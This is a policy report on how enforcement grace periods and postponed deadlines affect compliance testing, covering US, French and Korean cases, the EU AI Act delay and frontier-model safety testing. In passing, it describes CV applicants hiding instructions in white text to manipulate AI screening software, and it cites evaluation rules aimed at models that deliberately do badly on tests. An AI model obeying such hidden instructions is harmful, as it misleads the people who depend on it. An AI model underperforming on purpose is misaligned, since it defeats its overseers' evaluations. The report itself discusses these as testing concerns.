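When a regulator says it will not yet enforce a rule, some organisations use the time to do the required work properly, while others wait to see whether they will ever have to do it. Regulators in the United States, France and South Korea have delayed enforcement in this way. The French regulator published before-and-after measurements of tracking, which suggest that websites changed their behaviour. The measurements don't show how much testing anyone did.

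### Work now or wait

While a regulator holds off on enforcement, the expected penalty falls to almost nothing, but the duty and any contracts that depend on it remain in force. An injured person may still be able to sue, and a faulty system does as much harm as before. A promise not to enforce binds only the regulator that makes it, so another authority may still enforce the same rule.

The hypothetical firm's safety test costs €80,000 and, with trained inspectors, saves €105,000 in expected penalties. Suppose the regulator says it will not enforce the duty for six months. If the firm leaves the test until the last few weeks, it must hire outsiders in a hurry and pay €100,000, which is still less than the expected penalties it saves. But the legislature might drop the duty in the meantime, and then a firm that waited would pay nothing. If the chance of this is 10%, waiting costs €90,000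 on average, so the firm tests now. At 40%, waiting costs only €60,000, so the firm waits. The two choices cost the same at 20%.

The firm may test early to avoid its own losses. If an undiscovered fault would cost it an average of €30,000 in lawsuits and repairs during the window, it tests early unless the chance of repeal is above 50%. But if a late test costs no more than an early one and the firm cares only about penalties, it has no reason to start early.

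A firm that tests before the regulator has explained what it expects may have to test again, so waiting for guidance is sensible. A regulator that publishes its guidance near the end of a grace period therefore wastes much of the time it has granted.

The terms of non-enforcement can also change what firms work on. If a regulator suspends penalties for missing documents but keeps them for serious harm, a firm whose product could injure someone has more reason to test it than to document it, which reverses the usual incentive.

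| Window | Dates | What the regulator suspended | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US telehealth | 17 March 2020 to 9 August 2023 | HIPAA penalties for remote care given in good faith | Tied to the pandemic emergency, then fixed in 2023 |
| French cookie rules | 1 October 2020 to 31 March 2021 | Enforcement of the new rules, but not the older ones | Fixed at the start and kept |
| US Red Flags Rule | 1 November 2008 to 31 December 2010 | The FTC's enforcement of the whole rule | Moved repeatedly |
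| South Korea's AI Basic Act | From 22 January 2026, for at least a year | Most investigations and fines, except after serious harm | Not fixed |

### Telehealth during the pandemic

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, HHS allowed doctors to treat patients over popular apps such as FaceTime, Skype and Zoom (National Law Review). Providers had to act in good faith and use a private channel rather than a public broadcast, but the appointment could be about any illness (HHS notice, Federal Register, 2023). HHS also encouraged providers to protect patients' data, according to the law firm Akerman.

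This pause in enforcement was meant to keep patients in touch with their doctors. For three years, providers had no date to prepare for, because the pause would last as long as the public health emergency, which HHS could extend. In February 2023, HHS announced that the emergency would end on 11 May. Two months later, it gave telehealth providers 90 more days, until 9 August. Three other pandemic notices, including one for vaccine-booking software, ended in May with no extra time.

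HHS said that providers who had started remote appointments during the pandemic might need the 90 days to adjust, for example by switching to a vendor that would sign a business associate agreement and follow HIPAA. It also suggested reviewing policies and practices. AHA (2023), the news service of the American Hospital Association, reported that HHS had also published guidance on remote technology. A more secure app could protect patients better, but the notice doesn't mention risk analysis, and a provider could have followed much of the advice by signing a contract and editing a policy.

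HHS didn't require providers to report what they did with the time, so the notice can't show how many changed vendors or examined their software for weaknesses. Even if a survey in August 2023 had found poor risk analyses, it wouldn't have shown that the window caused them, because most health organisations already lacked an adequate analysis before the window opened.

One of the terms may have made honest evaluation easier. HHS promised not to penalise violations that the window covered, even after it closed. A clinic that examined its video software in July 2023 and found that the software had been exposing patients' data could therefore record this with less fear of a fine. Without such a promise, a thorough risk analysis can be used as evidence against the organisation that did it.

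### French cookie rules

France's window was much shorter and came with more supervision. In October 2020 the data protection regulator, CNIL, published new guidelines requiring websites to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them, and gave organisations six months to comply. Hogan Lovells' *CNIL Publishes FAQ Clarifying Cookie Use* (2021) reports that CNIL kept inspecting websites under its older guidelines in the meantime. CNIL also wrote to about 300 organisations in February 2021 to remind them to audit their sites and apps by 31 March, according to the Hunton Privacy Blog (2021).

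CNIL published practical recommendations and questions and answers along with the guidelines, so much of the guidance was available from the start. It added an explanation on 18 March, less than two weeks before the window closed, which was too late for a company that needed it to redesign a website.

CNIL began enforcement soon afterwards. In May 2021, it sent formal notices to 20 organisations, mostly large digital companies, giving them a month to comply or risk a fine of up to 2% of turnover, according to its *Cookies equally easily accepted or refused*. All of them complied within the month, according to DataGuidance's *France*. They had not made the change during six months without penalties, so lack of time probably wasn't what had stopped them, although the notices may also have made it clearer what they had to fix.

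Two more waves of orders followed. In all, 125 online checks led to 94 orders, so three quarters of the checks found non-compliance. CNIL may have picked sites it already suspected, so this share is a poor estimate of how many French sites failed to comply by the end of the grace period.

CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) covers the 1,000 most popular websites in France from January 2021 to August 2022. CNIL counted the third-party cookies, mostly from advertising and analytics companies, that each site used before the visitor had made any choice. The share of sites with more than six such cookies fell from 24% to 12%, and the share with none rose from 20% to 29%.

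The improvement was still there 17 months after the window closed, whereas websites were using as many outside vendors as before within months of the GDPR deadline in May 2018. Credible enforcement is a likely reason for the difference. CNIL imposed eight cookie penalties between 2020 and 2022, totalling €421 million. It opened sanction procedures against some of the largest companies, reasoning that they must have known about the new rules and had the means to comply.

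Still, the study can't separate the effect of the window from that of the orders and fines. Its measurements began halfway through the window, and it has no comparison group of websites outside CNIL's reach. CNIL was also assessing its own work, and some advertisers may have moved to tracking methods that don't use third-party cookies, which this count would miss.

The French case is also weak evidence about duties that are hard to verify, because an inspector can see within minutes whether a website has a button to refuse cookies. To meet the rules, many companies probably had to trace which cookies their sites were setting. That work would count as substantive evaluation, but CNIL measured only the results.

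### Five delays to the Red Flags Rule

The US Red Flags Rule required banks and other "creditors" to write and carry out a programme for spotting signs of identity theft. According to AAPC, an association for medical coders, the FTC applied the term "creditor" broadly enough to include any health-care provider that files an insurance claim and bills the patient later.

Organisations originally had to comply by 1 November 2008. The FTC moved its enforcement date to May 2009, then to August, then to November, then to June 2010, and finally to the end of that year. Mahony (2010), in *FTC Delays Enforcement of Red Flags Rule on Identity Theft*, counted the last move as the fifth delay and the second at the request of Congress. When the FTC (2010) announced it, the agency quoted its chairman, Jon Leibowitz, as saying that "endless extensions delay enforcement".

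The later delays came about because Congress was deciding whom the rule should cover, and had little to do with whether organisations were ready. A small practice that expected an exemption therefore had good reason to do nothing. Faegre Drinker's *Red (Flags) Mean Stop* (2010) reports that the House of Representatives had unanimously passed a bill to exempt law firms and accounting firms, among others. Pillsbury, another law firm, wrote that a court had already excluded lawyers and that doctors wanted the same treatment. It also observed that many businesses were struggling to work out whether the rule applied to them.

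Repeated delay penalises firms that prepare on time. Suppose one dental practice spent $3,000 setting up a programme by November 2008 and $100 a month running it. By the end of 2010 it would have spent $5,600, while a practice that ignored every date would have spent nothing. The first practice may have prevented some identity theft, but if Congress had exempted dentists, the second would never have had to pay for a programme. Lawyers who prepared early did spend money on a duty that a court then removed.

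Each delay also makes the next date less believable. By early 2010 the FTC had postponed each of the four previous enforcement dates, so a firm could reasonably have thought another delay much more likely than not. An extension only postpones the cost of complying, but it gives Congress more time to remove the duty. Firms that come to expect delays from one regulator may expect them from others.

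The FTC used the time to explain the rule. Its staff wrote a guide for businesses, released a video and helped trade associations draft model policies. They also produced an online form that low-risk organisations could fill in to create a programme. Such a form may be enough for a small practice with regular patients. But it also makes it easy to produce a written programme without checking how a thief could open an account in a patient's name, so some of this help may have encouraged symbolic compliance.

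The FTC gave no figures on how many firms had a working programme at any of these dates, so the case is much better evidence about incentives than about what firms did. Other federal agencies kept to the original date for the institutions they supervised, so comparing the two groups before and after November 2008 could show whether the delays reduced effort. The comparison would have to allow for the differences between, say, a bank and a dentist.

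### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI or "high-impact" AI, roughly the Korean equivalent of the EU's high-risk systems. Providers of high-impact systems must also manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, the science ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The law firm Shin & Kim says the grace period also covers corrective orders.

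The ministry planned from early on to soften the law in this way. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time* that the ministry had told the new president's planning team that suspending fines would have much the same effect as delaying the provision. In October 2025, a member of parliament asked for a three-year grace period for start-ups, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*.

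About a month before the Act took effect, the Startup Alliance surveyed 101 AI start-ups, and only 2% said they had a plan and were working on it, Asia Business Daily reported. Another 48.5% didn't know the details of the law and hadn't prepared. Some may have been relying on the promised grace period, but many evidently knew too little about the law to have done so.

By September 2026, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, according to 조 (2026) in the Electronic Times article *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. The largest group, 212, concerned transparency, such as how to label AI-generated content, and 117 asked what counts as high-impact AI. This suggests that some firms were using the period before enforcement to work out their duties, but mainly whether the law covered them and what they had to display. A company that doesn't yet know whether its product is high-impact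 is unlikely to have begun the risk management that the Act requires for such products.

The guidance on safety took longer. The Act has a separate duty to identify and reduce risks from the largest AI systems, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations that also meet other criteria. In August 2026, seven months into the grace period, the ministry's notice on how to fulfil this duty was still a draft. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), a submission from a software industry group, asked the ministry to delay the notice until work on revising the Act was complete.

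The Act itself may also change. Members of parliament introduced nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models, and another would exempt simple AI-assisted editing from the labelling duty. In October, a federation of large businesses proposed 19 changes and objected to the Act's treatment of AI that companies use only internally (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). In November, a lawyer complained that it was still unclear which companies had which duties (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

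By early December 2026, less than two months before the first year ends, the Korean ministry did not appear to have announced an extension or a final date. Companies face much the same uncertainty as American firms did under the Red Flags Rule, since both the rule and the enforcement date may change. However, the ministry has not yet broken a promise about the date, because it promised only a minimum delay.

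The end of the grace period may not change much. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece about the 2025 draft of the detailed rules, Min points out that the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company with a 30% chance of receiving that fine would face an expected cost of about $6,000, which would justify six days of a skilled tester's time at $1,000 a day. An order to suspend a service could cost far more, so the ministry's willingness to issue such orders may matter more than the fines.

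The exception for serious harm is the most promising part of the Korean terms because it leaves companies some reason to look for faults that could kill someone, even while they face no fine for a missing label. But it does little to encourage tests for less visible harms, such as hiring software that wrongly rejects applicants, because the ministry may never learn of them. These accounts include no figures on whether Korean firms have tested more or less since January.

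### What a firm would buy without a window

Supporters of windows can reasonably argue that a firm facing immediate penalties will do whatever it can document fastest. It can adapt a template policy in an afternoon, but may need months to test a system and fix what it finds. In the earlier worked example, a window that provided 40 more person-days would give the firm time to run the test as well as write the file, but the firm would run the test only if it expected trained inspectors afterwards. A window therefore encourages testing most when the regulator uses the same months to train its staff.

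A legislature could provide the same extra time by moving the application date. But a regulator can open a non-enforcement window quickly and limit it to certain breaches or firms, as CNIL did by continuing to enforce its older rules.

But a non-enforcement window is less fair to conscientious firms than a later application date. A company that obeys the law whether or not anyone will fine it has to comply from the first day, so only its less scrupulous competitors get extra time to test. A later date would give all of them the same amount of time.

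## Have the AI Act's changing dates helped or hurt the testing of high-risk systems?

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems by 16 months for listed uses, such as hiring, and by 12 months for regulated products. The extra time will help testing if providers get usable test methods well before the new dates, which looked doubtful at the end of 2026. The postponement also has a drawback that could last much longer than 16 months, because a system that reaches the market before the duties take effect is exempt from them until its design changes significantly.

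### What a provider has to do

The company that sells CV-sorting software has to begin with risk management. Under Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text, it must list the harm its software could do when recruiters use it as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways, such as rejecting the lower-ranked half of the CVs unread. It then has to reduce those risks through better design as far as is technically feasible, warn customers about the rest, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Tests should help it choose between fixes, so a single test just before launch would come too late to be much use. After launch, the company has to repeat this process with what it learns from real use.

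Article 10 requires the company to train and test its software on relevant and representative data, and to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. To find out whether the software rejects more applicants from an ethnic minority, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects as sensitive data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the full text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets providers use such data to find and correct bias if no other data would do. They must keep it secure, share it with nobody and delete it afterwards. The original Act put this permission in Article 10, so it would have started only with the other high-risk duties. The amendment moved it to an article that already applies, so providers can use sensitive data to look for bias during the delay.

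Article 11 covers the technical file, for which smaller companies may use a simplified form. The amendment extends this option to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. A shorter file would leave more time for testing, but this might not be enough. The firm in the earlier worked example had 100 person-days for a 60-day file and an 80-day test, so the form would have to cut the file to 20 days to leave time for the whole test.

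To meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the CV company could check how often its software ranks a weaker candidate above a stronger one, whether changing the font changes the score, and whether applicants can raise their scores by hiding instructions in white text. The company also needs automatic logs, instructions for customers, a way for people to oversee the software, and a quality management system, which sets out procedures and responsibilities for building and maintaining the software.

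### What a provider can do without standards

None of these duties legally depends on a harmonised standard. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. Article 8 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*) requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so they have a target even without a standard.

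Companies have no assurance that a regulator will find their tests good enough. Suppose the CV company allows rejection rates for men and women to differ by up to five percentage points. A regulator might later accept no more than two, or prefer to compare only equally qualified applicants. If the company follows a harmonised standard that settles the question, the law presumes that it has complied.

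This uncertainty affects some of the work much more than the rest. If 50 of the test's 80 days are spent collecting CVs and building the software that runs the comparisons, changing the measure would waste at most the other 30. Listing the possible harms or trying to break into the system would be useful under almost any future standard.

The table compares what providers can already do and the state of the standards in July 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

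| Duty | Work a provider can do without a standard | Standard in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | List harms, set pass marks, test and fix faults | Draft, in public consultation until 30 July |
| Data and bias | Compare results between groups of people | Two drafts, consultation expected in September |
| Technical file | Gather the items listed in Annex IV | Annex IV already sets the contents |
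| Logging | Record what the system does and when | Draft, in public consultation until 20 August |
| Cybersecurity | Stage attacks on the system | Draft, in public consultation until 30 July |
| Quality management | Assign responsibilities and write procedures | Approved, awaiting publication |

### Who checks the work

For hiring and most other listed uses, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. Nobody outside the CV company has to look at its tests before the first sale, although a national authority can ask for the file later.

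Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only listed use that may need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. Providers can choose to assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue as a substitute.

Regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the outside check by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Late standards therefore create extra work for outside assessors, because manufacturers that could have assessed themselves have to find a notified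 body. (AI in machinery is now an exception. The amendment moved it to separate machinery rules, to which the Commission must add similar requirements by August 2028.)

A shortage of assessors could therefore explain poor testing of face recognition or medical devices, but it is unlikely to explain poor testing of hiring software, which providers assess themselves. For hiring software, the more important shortage is of national authorities able to judge whether those assessments are any good.

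### How the dates moved

The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the compliance date for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In May 2023, the Commission had already asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the supporting standards by April 2025. If they had met that deadline, providers of listed systems would have had about 16 months to apply the standards.

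CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. The Commission made a new request in the second quarter of 2025, and a presentation by the Council of the EU gives the new deadline as August 2026. The European Parliament's timeline gives August 2025, which seems less likely because the request dates from June of that year. Most of the standards missed both dates. The Council's presentation also projected delivery in the second half of 2026, so officials by then expected the standards to arrive at about the same time as the duties or later.

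In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other help. According to the compliance website Agent Liability EU (2026), the duties on listed uses would have started on 2 December 2027 unless the Commission decided earlier that adequate compliance tools existed. Parliament and the Council replaced this mechanism with fixed delays, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For listed uses, they kept the latest date in the proposal. This gave providers certainty, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready early. Under both versions, the duties would start by December 2027 even if the standards were still missing.

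The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, gives two main reasons for the delay: standards and guidance were late, and national authorities were not ready in time. It states that these problems would "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the duties and could make them much more expensive to implement. Neither reason concerns how much testing providers had done.

For eight months, providers had to prepare for a date that would probably move. In the earlier example of a non-enforcement window, waiting became cheaper than testing once the chance of repeal passed 20%. A postponement has the same effect as a repeal on a company that can launch its product before the new date, because the duties don't apply to systems already on the market by then. Companies close to a launch therefore had good reason to put off any test they planned only because of the law. Negotiators reached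 a provisional deal in May 2026, about three months before the old deadline, which removed most of the doubt.

Some simpler duties kept their date. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that from August companies still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. A bank therefore needs a notice on its chatbot, but until December 2027 it has no duty under the Act to test the software that decides who gets a loan. The duty that an inspector can check in seconds came first. Lawmakers had a sensible reason for this order, since a notice needs much less technical guidance than a test.

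### Standards and assessors at the end of 2026

The first standard to be ready, EN 18286, covers quality management and is the furthest from testing. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and described it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date of its entry into force as a harmonised standard. A good quality management system can make testing more regular, for instance by naming someone who may stop a launch, but it won't give the CV company a method for measuring bias.

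A week after that date, the European Parliament's researchers said it was the only harmonised standard published for high-risk systems and the rest were still in development. The same technical committee has published other documents, including a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, according to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. The committee still had risk management on its list of drafts.

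EN 18286 gives a rough idea of when the other standards might arrive. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC expected to open the public consultation on it within weeks, so EN 18286 took nearly a year to go from consultation to legal effect. If the drafts on bias and data quality went to consultation in September 2026 as planned and take equally long, they will be ready around September 2027. The CV company would then have about three months to apply the standards most relevant to its product, close to the twelve weeks it had in the opening example.

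The standards could arrive sooner, because CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure. Under the *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in consultation can skip the formal vote, and its drafters deal with the comments in the next version. EN 18286 went through a formal vote anyway, so later standards may be quicker. But an expert could point out a weak test during the consultation and still find it in the published standard. Once the standard is harmonised, providers that use the weak test would be presumed to comply. Lambert and colleagues found that auditors with fewer days did worse work, and the same may be true of people who write test methods.

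The development of EU standards for AI is also hard for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to be more open about it, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026).

Some of the official guidance will also come late. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after their sale, only three months before the first duties apply. It is further ahead with a template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out, though a template is presumably easier to finish than a method of measuring bias. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the draft template is open for comment until 15 January 2027 and that the Commission invited users to try it.

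The supply of assessors depends partly on governments. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that supervise the Act, but many missed the deadline. Hanane Taidi, who heads the assessors' trade body TIC Council, told Euronews (2025) that assessment bodies could not obtain notified status until those authorities existed. TIC Council's members earn money from assessments, so they have an interest in a quick start, but Taidi was describing a legal requirement.

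The amendment tries to increase the supply of assessment bodies. Those that already assess medical devices or other regulated products can apply for designation under the AI Act through a single procedure. They must apply by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin, and in the meantime can assess AI systems in those products if their existing approval shows the necessary competence. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, September 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo wrote that bodies able to work across all these laws remained scarce, and that the simpler procedure would help only if enough of them qualified.

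Private testing services are growing too. In October, the certification organisation BSI launched schemes for assessing high-risk biometrics, large language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). Providers can use these schemes to find faults well before the deadline, but a private scheme alone doesn't replace a notified body's assessment where the law requires one.

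### The reward for launching early

The exemption for systems already on the market gives providers a reason to launch before the duties begin. Suppose the CV company plans to release a new product in February 2028. At the prices in the earlier worked example, the file would cost it €60,000 and the test €80,000. If it released the product in November 2027 instead, the AI Act would require neither. Even if rushing cost €50,000 in overtime and bugs, the company would save €90,000.

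The exemption can also discourage repairs. Say the company later discovers that its software marks down people who took time off to raise children. The fault will cost it €100,000 in lost customers, and a redesign would cost €30,000, so normally the company would fix it. But if the redesign counts as a significant change, the company also has to produce the file and run the test, which raises the total to €170,000 and makes it cheaper to leave the fault alone.

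Providers can't be sure which repairs would have this effect. The amended Article 111 refers to "significant changes", while the explanatory part of the regulation allows further sales as long as the design "remains unchanged". A cautious company might avoid even small improvements.

Postponing the date made the exemption larger. Under the original Act, hiring software that first went on sale in, say, March 2027 would have had to comply from the start. Now it doesn't have to comply until someone redesigns it, which might never happen, so its delay could be far longer than 16 months.

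Companies can gain only so much from the exemption. Many AI products change so often that they will soon lose it, and large customers may insist on compliance whatever the law allows. Discrimination law also still applies. It would be harsh to make companies withdraw products that were lawful when they designed them, but that is a much better reason to exempt a product that was on sale in 2024 than one that a company hurries out in November 2027.

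### Was the delay a good idea?

Supporters of the delay argue that duties without agreed methods mostly produce paperwork. The law firm Cooley says that without the delay, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance before the benchmarks were finished, and that the extra time should let them build meaningful compliance programmes around the standards. Under the old date, the CV company could have picked whichever measure of bias made its software look best, and an inspector would have struggled to object.

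Experience with the GDPR partly supports this argument, since many organisations had to do impact assessments before they knew how to do them. But interviews by Wairimu and colleagues suggest that the problem lasted for years, so organisations evidently need more than time to develop a method.

Opponents of the delay say it leaves people without protection. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticizes the Commission for reopening the law before some of its most important safeguards had started to apply, instead of providing guidance, resources and timely standards. If the CV company's customers receive 10,000 applications a month, the software will sort 160,000 applications during the delay without the Act requiring a test for bias. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have already paid for their tests, while competitors that did nothing have lost little and can still use the exemption.

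Caroli objects that the governments' delays were a more important cause of the postponement than the lack of standards, because the Act could have applied without standards but not without national authorities to enforce it. If she is right, the postponement mainly gave governments time, and many providers could have tested their systems by August 2026.

Raposo is more concerned about what the duties demand than about when they start. The standards have to cover fields as different as health care, policing and education, so one that works in a hospital may be almost meaningless elsewhere. The CV company might therefore not know which test to run even if a standard on bias were published on time. Raposo expects some providers to still be waiting for standards on the new date, and writes that the amendment "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". The Good Lobby, a civil-society group,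 likewise argues that a delay is not a solution.

This criticism goes a little too far, because some of the changes should make testing easier. Providers can now use sensitive data to look for bias, and makers of regulated products can run trials in real-world conditions under the Act's safeguards. But the amendment also gave member states another year, until August 2027, to open their regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new systems under official supervision. If a sandbox opens at that deadline, companies will have four months to use it before the first high-risk duties apply.

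The case for delay is strong for tests that need an agreed measure and for products that need an outside assessor. It is weaker for hiring software, because providers do their own assessments and could already list the likely harms, compare rejection rates and test whether the rankings can be manipulated. The exemption is the hardest part to defend because it rewards companies for finishing before the deadline without doing the work the deadline was meant to prompt.

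### Readiness or testing?

In 2025 and 2026, people mostly measured readiness for the law. The number of finished standards or designated authorities shows whether a provider could get help, but neither those counts nor the banks' relief at the delay shows whether a provider looked for faults.

Interviews with providers come somewhat closer to an answer. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) held in-depth interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral, which makes language models, and the defence company Helsing. They asked how companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms, were dealing with the coming standards. Such interviews can reveal obstacles that a questionnaire would miss, but interviews with 23 leading organisations can't show what share of all providers had run a proper test. The paper also appeared in March 2025, eight months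 before the Commission proposed the delay.

Even a large survey could give the wrong impression of how much testing companies do if it asked only whether they were prepared. For example, a start-up in the Korean survey could truthfully have said it was working on a plan after hiring a law firm to draft its policies. Another might have said it had no plan for the law even though its engineers checked every release for bias.

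Researchers would learn more by asking companies when they last tested a high-risk system, what faults they found and what they changed as a result. The test dates matter because a company could have tested heavily until November 2025 and then stopped, or started only when the extra time made a thorough test possible. Companies might exaggerate, so researchers would also want to see some dated test reports. Job advertisements, which Koutroumpis and colleagues used to study the GDPR, would be easier to check and could show whether demand for AI testers changed after the postponement.

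The standards will also be published at different times, which should help to separate the possible causes. A sharp rise in bias testing soon after the bias standard is published would suggest that companies had lacked a method, while a rise only in the last weeks before 2 December 2027 would suggest that they were waiting for the deadline. If an unusual number of high-risk products go on sale in November 2027, the exemption will probably be the reason.

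## Is testing of frontier AI models squeezed by legal dates or by release dates?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, choose their own launch dates, and no law stops them from delaying a launch for more safety tests. But a delay may let a competitor launch first, and this pressure seems to have cut testing time more than any legal deadline has. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, so this may not be true of other companies.

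### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety-testing a new model from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which covers the same report, adds that some testers had less than a week, whereas OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. A tester who was still working on the models at the time called this reckless.

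OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. When a journalist later asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out rules for testing and releasing models, so it isn't evidence of how long the testers had.

Automation probably explains some of the reduction, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. It helps less with an unfamiliar danger. A biologist who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, for example, has to learn how the model behaves, try several approaches and follow up surprising answers.

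The figures also depend on which version of the model people count. In a filing reproduced in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI states that more than 100 outside testers had access to GPT-4o for several months before its launch in 2024. They worked on successive versions from different stages of training. Suppose testers receive an early version in January and the final one five days before a launch in May. The company's claim of four months of testing and a tester's complaint of only five days would both be true. Early tests give engineers time to fix the problems they find, but later training can give a model new abilities or weaken its safeguards, so the final version needs testing too.

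At least one outside evaluator also had less time than it wanted. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had spent a relatively short time evaluating OpenAI's o3, which was released the same month.

No legal deadline easily explains these cuts. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025, and California's law on frontier models didn't apply until January 2026. A company could have rushed a model out before August 2025, because models released by then have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify, so it presumably wasn't trying to beat the legal date.

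### A deadline for publishing safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies later made the same promise. A safety framework explains how a company will look for severe risks in its models and which findings would lead it to hold a model back.

About a dozen of the 20 had published something by the summit or within weeks of it. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first ten days of February, a last-minute rush much like the one before the GDPR deadline. xAI published only a draft and missed its own May deadline for the final version by about three months.

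Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they made the Seoul promise, so the deadline didn't prompt all of these documents. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), dated three days before the Paris summit, cites a framework from December 2023. The deadline probably did lead companies that had no framework, such as Amazon and Microsoft, to write one, or at least to write it sooner. Writing it is unlikely to have taken much time from testing at companies of that size.

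METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares AI companies' published safety frameworks and finds several common features. The companies state when and how often they will evaluate a model, for instance during training and before release. They also intend to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it, and to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

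A promise to test a model before release doesn't ensure that the testing is thorough, since five days of testing would fulfil it as well as five months. OpenAI had adopted a framework more than a year before the Financial Times reported the cuts. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the release of a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. The executives who want to launch on time therefore also decide whether the model is safe enough, subject to oversight by a board committee.

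### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It requires them to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, to protect their models from theft, and to report serious incidents. The EU left the date for these duties unchanged when it postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

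The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts, sets out one way for companies to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies don't have to sign it, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that they comply. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model, and may release it only if they find the risks acceptable. Most of the code's dates depend on when the company releases its model.

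| What the company must do | When |
|---|---|
| Approve its safety framework | No later than four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
| Complete a full risk assessment, including tests of the model | Before release, and before any later change that undermines the earlier assessment |
| Give the regulator a report on the model | By release, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions |
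| Update the report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Review its safety framework | At least every 12 months |

The 15-day allowance is unusual because it gives companies extra time for the paperwork but not for the tests. A company can use it only if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, judges that the company is acting in good faith. The company must also submit an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. A company with too few staff can therefore finish testing first and write up the details after the launch. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, by contrast, require the technical file to be ready before the system is sold.

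The code also asks for demanding tests, which must include open-ended exploration and reduce the chance that the model deliberately does badly. Testers must be as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and they need adequate access and resources. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), qualified outside evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company that starts looking a week before launch will probably find nobody available, so much depends on whether such a late search counts as reasonable.

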